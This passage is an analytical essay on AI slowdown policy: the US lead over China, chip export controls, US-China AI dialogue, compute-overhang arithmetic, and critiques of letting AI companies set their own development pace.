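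A slowdown is probably the hardest practice to spread this way. A company loses little by copying a rival's risk report, but it loses six weeks by copying a six-week delay, and gains six weeks on the rival if it declines. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but they didn't have to give up anything to do so.

### The American lead over China

The gap between countries is wider. In September Trump put the American lead at about a year, according to 华侨网's *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC report. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says the lead had been three to six months and is stretching to nine. The nine-month figure is partly a forecast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

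Chinese developers had stayed close to their American rivals with the help of American technology. They used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and trained their models on answers from better American models, a method called distillation. Parekh writes that in November the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three at once.

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put the total computing power Huawei produces at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

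Smuggling would not close that gap. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei would then have about as much memory as Nvidia, but Nvidia would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

Renting chips through foreign cloud services matters more. An October forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates that Chinese users will have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips this way by the end of 2027, up from one million in 2026. The US Commerce Department restricted that access three weeks after the forecast. If the new rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of the computing power that has kept them within months of the leaders.

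### Followers who copy the leader

A country that keeps up by copying threatens a slowdown less than one that keeps up through its own work. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and would keep pace if nobody slowed down. A share c of their progress comes from copying, and American companies slow to a fraction f of their old pace. If the gains from copying fall in proportion, the American lead shrinks each month by

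(1 − c)(1 − f) months.

At half pace, the leader loses its lead after 18 months if China copies nothing (c = 0) and after 36 months if half of China's progress comes from copying.

Suppose dangerous AI was a year away at the old American pace, and China is nine months behind. At half pace, American companies need two years. If China's progress is independent, it still needs 21 months, so it gets there first and the slowdown delays dangerous AI by only nine months. If half of China's progress comes from copying American work, China slows too and needs 28 months. American companies then get there first, and the delay is a full year. Against a fully independent rival, a country acting alone cannot delay dangerous AI by more than its lead.

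The formula overstates the case for the slowdown, because a follower nine months behind still has nine months of existing American work to copy. It also leaves out any extra effort China might make once it saw a chance to overtake the United States.

### Export controls

Limits on chip sales slow capabilities research in the rival country. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The H200 is still the best chip China can buy with a licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying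 to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The controls widen the American lead now, but they also give China a strong reason to become independent of American technology. If it did, a later American slowdown would do less to hold China back.

Some critics object to the race itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to a belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, and argues that such a race would have many losers and no winners. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for three bills to tighten the controls, but wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an aggressively adversarial framing does not help bring about good outcomes. Anthropic favours the controls because it wants democracies to shape the rules for AI. That reason concerns who would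 hold power over AI and does not address the danger that nobody could control it.

### Whether a deal with China is necessary

Lifland thinks a sufficient slowdown would probably require international coordination, because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. He reads Amodei's November essay as implying that choices within the United States could be enough. Amodei does not say so explicitly, and his September plan included an attempt to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls.

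Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei wants an extra year or two. A nine-month lead, lengthened by controls and by China's dependence on copying, might cover the lower end of that, but it could not cover a decade. The early pause that Lifland wants is therefore partly meant to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed, he would also look for ways to slow China down.

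### What the two governments have agreed

Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow AI. When Trump was asked in September whether he feared AI would cause human extinction, he said he was not worried at all and was concerned about losing the race. Later that month, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out export controls.

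When Xi Jinping visited the White House a few days later, the two countries adopted the idea and set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). But within a week, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

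Trump chose a voluntary approach at home. The White House accord of 29 September, signed by the heads of six large technology companies, includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much more, and introduced a bill that would halt the development of advanced AI until the federal government has safety rules.

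In November Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The only one Bessent described was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The disputes over chips remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

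China's intentions are also unclear. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese company Zhipu, meanwhile, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The article could be evidence that China would discuss a slowdown, but nothing here suggests that China would accept one.

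### Unused chips and ideas

Even a slowdown that every rival joined could fail when it ended because of an overhang, the unused computing power, ideas or money that builds up during a slowdown. The size of the overhang is the difference between the best system developers could build if the restriction ended that day and the best they have already built.

The objection that later catch-up would cancel a slowdown was prominent in the 2023 debate about a pause. Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that building AGI sooner would probably make the final stage slower and safer, because less spare computing power would have accumulated. By early 2024 he was seeking investors for a huge expansion of chip production, which would increase that surplus. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and that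 safety researchers would have only old models to study while it lasted.

Whether later catch-up cancels a pause depends partly on how large a training run dangerous AI requires. Suppose the stock of AI chips triples every year and the largest training run normally grows with it. A two-year pause holds training runs at today's size while the stock of chips keeps growing. When it ends, companies have nine times as many chips and can train a model with nine times as much computing power, skipping all the sizes in between. If dangerous AI needs a run 20 times today's, companies reach it after 2.7 years with or without the pause, so the pause gains no time and removes the intermediate models that might have given a warning. If it needed a run only five times today's, the pause would gain six months, because companies would otherwise have reached that size six months before the pause ended.

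The table compares this pause with other designs that also last two years. It counts only computing power.

| Design | Largest sudden jump | Delay to a run 20 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, then no limit | 9-fold | None |
| Pause, then a limit that triples at once and again every six months | 3-fold | 3 months |
| Pause, with the chip stock growing 1.5-fold a year instead of tripling | 2.25-fold | 15 months |
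| No pause, but capabilities research gets 15% of computing power instead of 64% | 4.3-fold | None |

Slowing chip production has the largest effect in this example, because the chips that weren't made are still missing when the pause ends. Ending the pause gradually gains little time but lets people study each new size of model before the next. With the percentage cap, the jump stays at 4.3-fold however long the rule lasts, while the jump after a pause triples with each year the pause is extended.

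The table makes the cap look weaker than it would be in practice because it leaves out improvements in methods. During a pause on large training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods on small ones. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, two years of improvement turn the nine-fold jump into a 36-fold one. Capping the computing power for all capabilities research also slows the search for better methods, so fewer unused improvements build up.

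The overhang also depends on how a government enforces a pause. Lifland and colleagues' simplest option would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. This is cheap because the companies keep earning, but that income also lets them keep buying chips. A pause that cut their income would probably slow those purchases. The group's milder option would reserve 70% of computing power for customers in addition to the 25% for published research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

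The overhang argument is therefore a strong objection to a short pause on training runs that leaves chip production unchanged, but a much weaker objection to a rule that limits chips or is lifted in steps. It also assumes that companies can quickly use whatever has piled up. A company that had skipped several model sizes would probably run into technical problems that it would otherwise have solved one at a time. Spare chips can help sustain an agreement, because each country knows that if it cheated, the other could restart quickly, though they would also let a country that cheated move faster.

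### Who sets the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting AI companies design the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he says is currently winning the race. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay listing the company on the stock market.

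Karpf's most specific criticism is that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would not be independent of it. Amodei takes bank supervisors as a model, but they are there because the government requires them. Evaluators who worked in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its employees' pay would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its employees, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Anthropic was able to narrow METR's assessment midway, which partly supports his criticism.

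The charge of self-interest predates the pacing essays. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help the leader. If a rival is three months behind and both companies halve their pace, the rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader is now. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

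Some of Amodei's later proposals would restrict Anthropic too. In his November essay, he proposes letting the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, generally leaving states free to pass stricter laws, and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Karpf prefers tougher enforcement of existing law by agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which could begin without the industry's help. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own. It is a particularly weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

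Antitrust law is another reason not to leave the pace of AI development to the companies. It bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which could include a private agreement to develop AI more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding.

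A company can legally slow down on its own, and rivals can jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, but they would risk violating antitrust law by agreeing on a pace among themselves. Amodei's plan for coordination among companies therefore relies on government support. Congress could provide it by setting the limits itself or by exempting a supervised agreement from antitrust law. An exemption would leave more of the design to the companies, which Karpf warns against.

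The present US government wants to stay ahead of China, so it is not a neutral alternative. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but the standards in the accord he signed with AI CEOs are voluntary. For now, each American company largely sets its own pace.
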